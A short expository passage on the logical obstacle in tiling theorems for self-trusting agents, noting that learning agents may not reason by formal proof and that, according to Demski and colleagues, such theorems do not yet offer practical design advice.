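The obstacle may also matter less than it seems because real agents may not make decisions by formal proof. A learning system could use logic as a tool and learn from experience when to rely on it. The critic of the LessWrong proposal accepted this response as legitimate, but noted that it does not solve the puzzle for anyone who wants to use logic to describe how an agent decides. It also leaves the designer of a learning system without a theorem to rely on. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.
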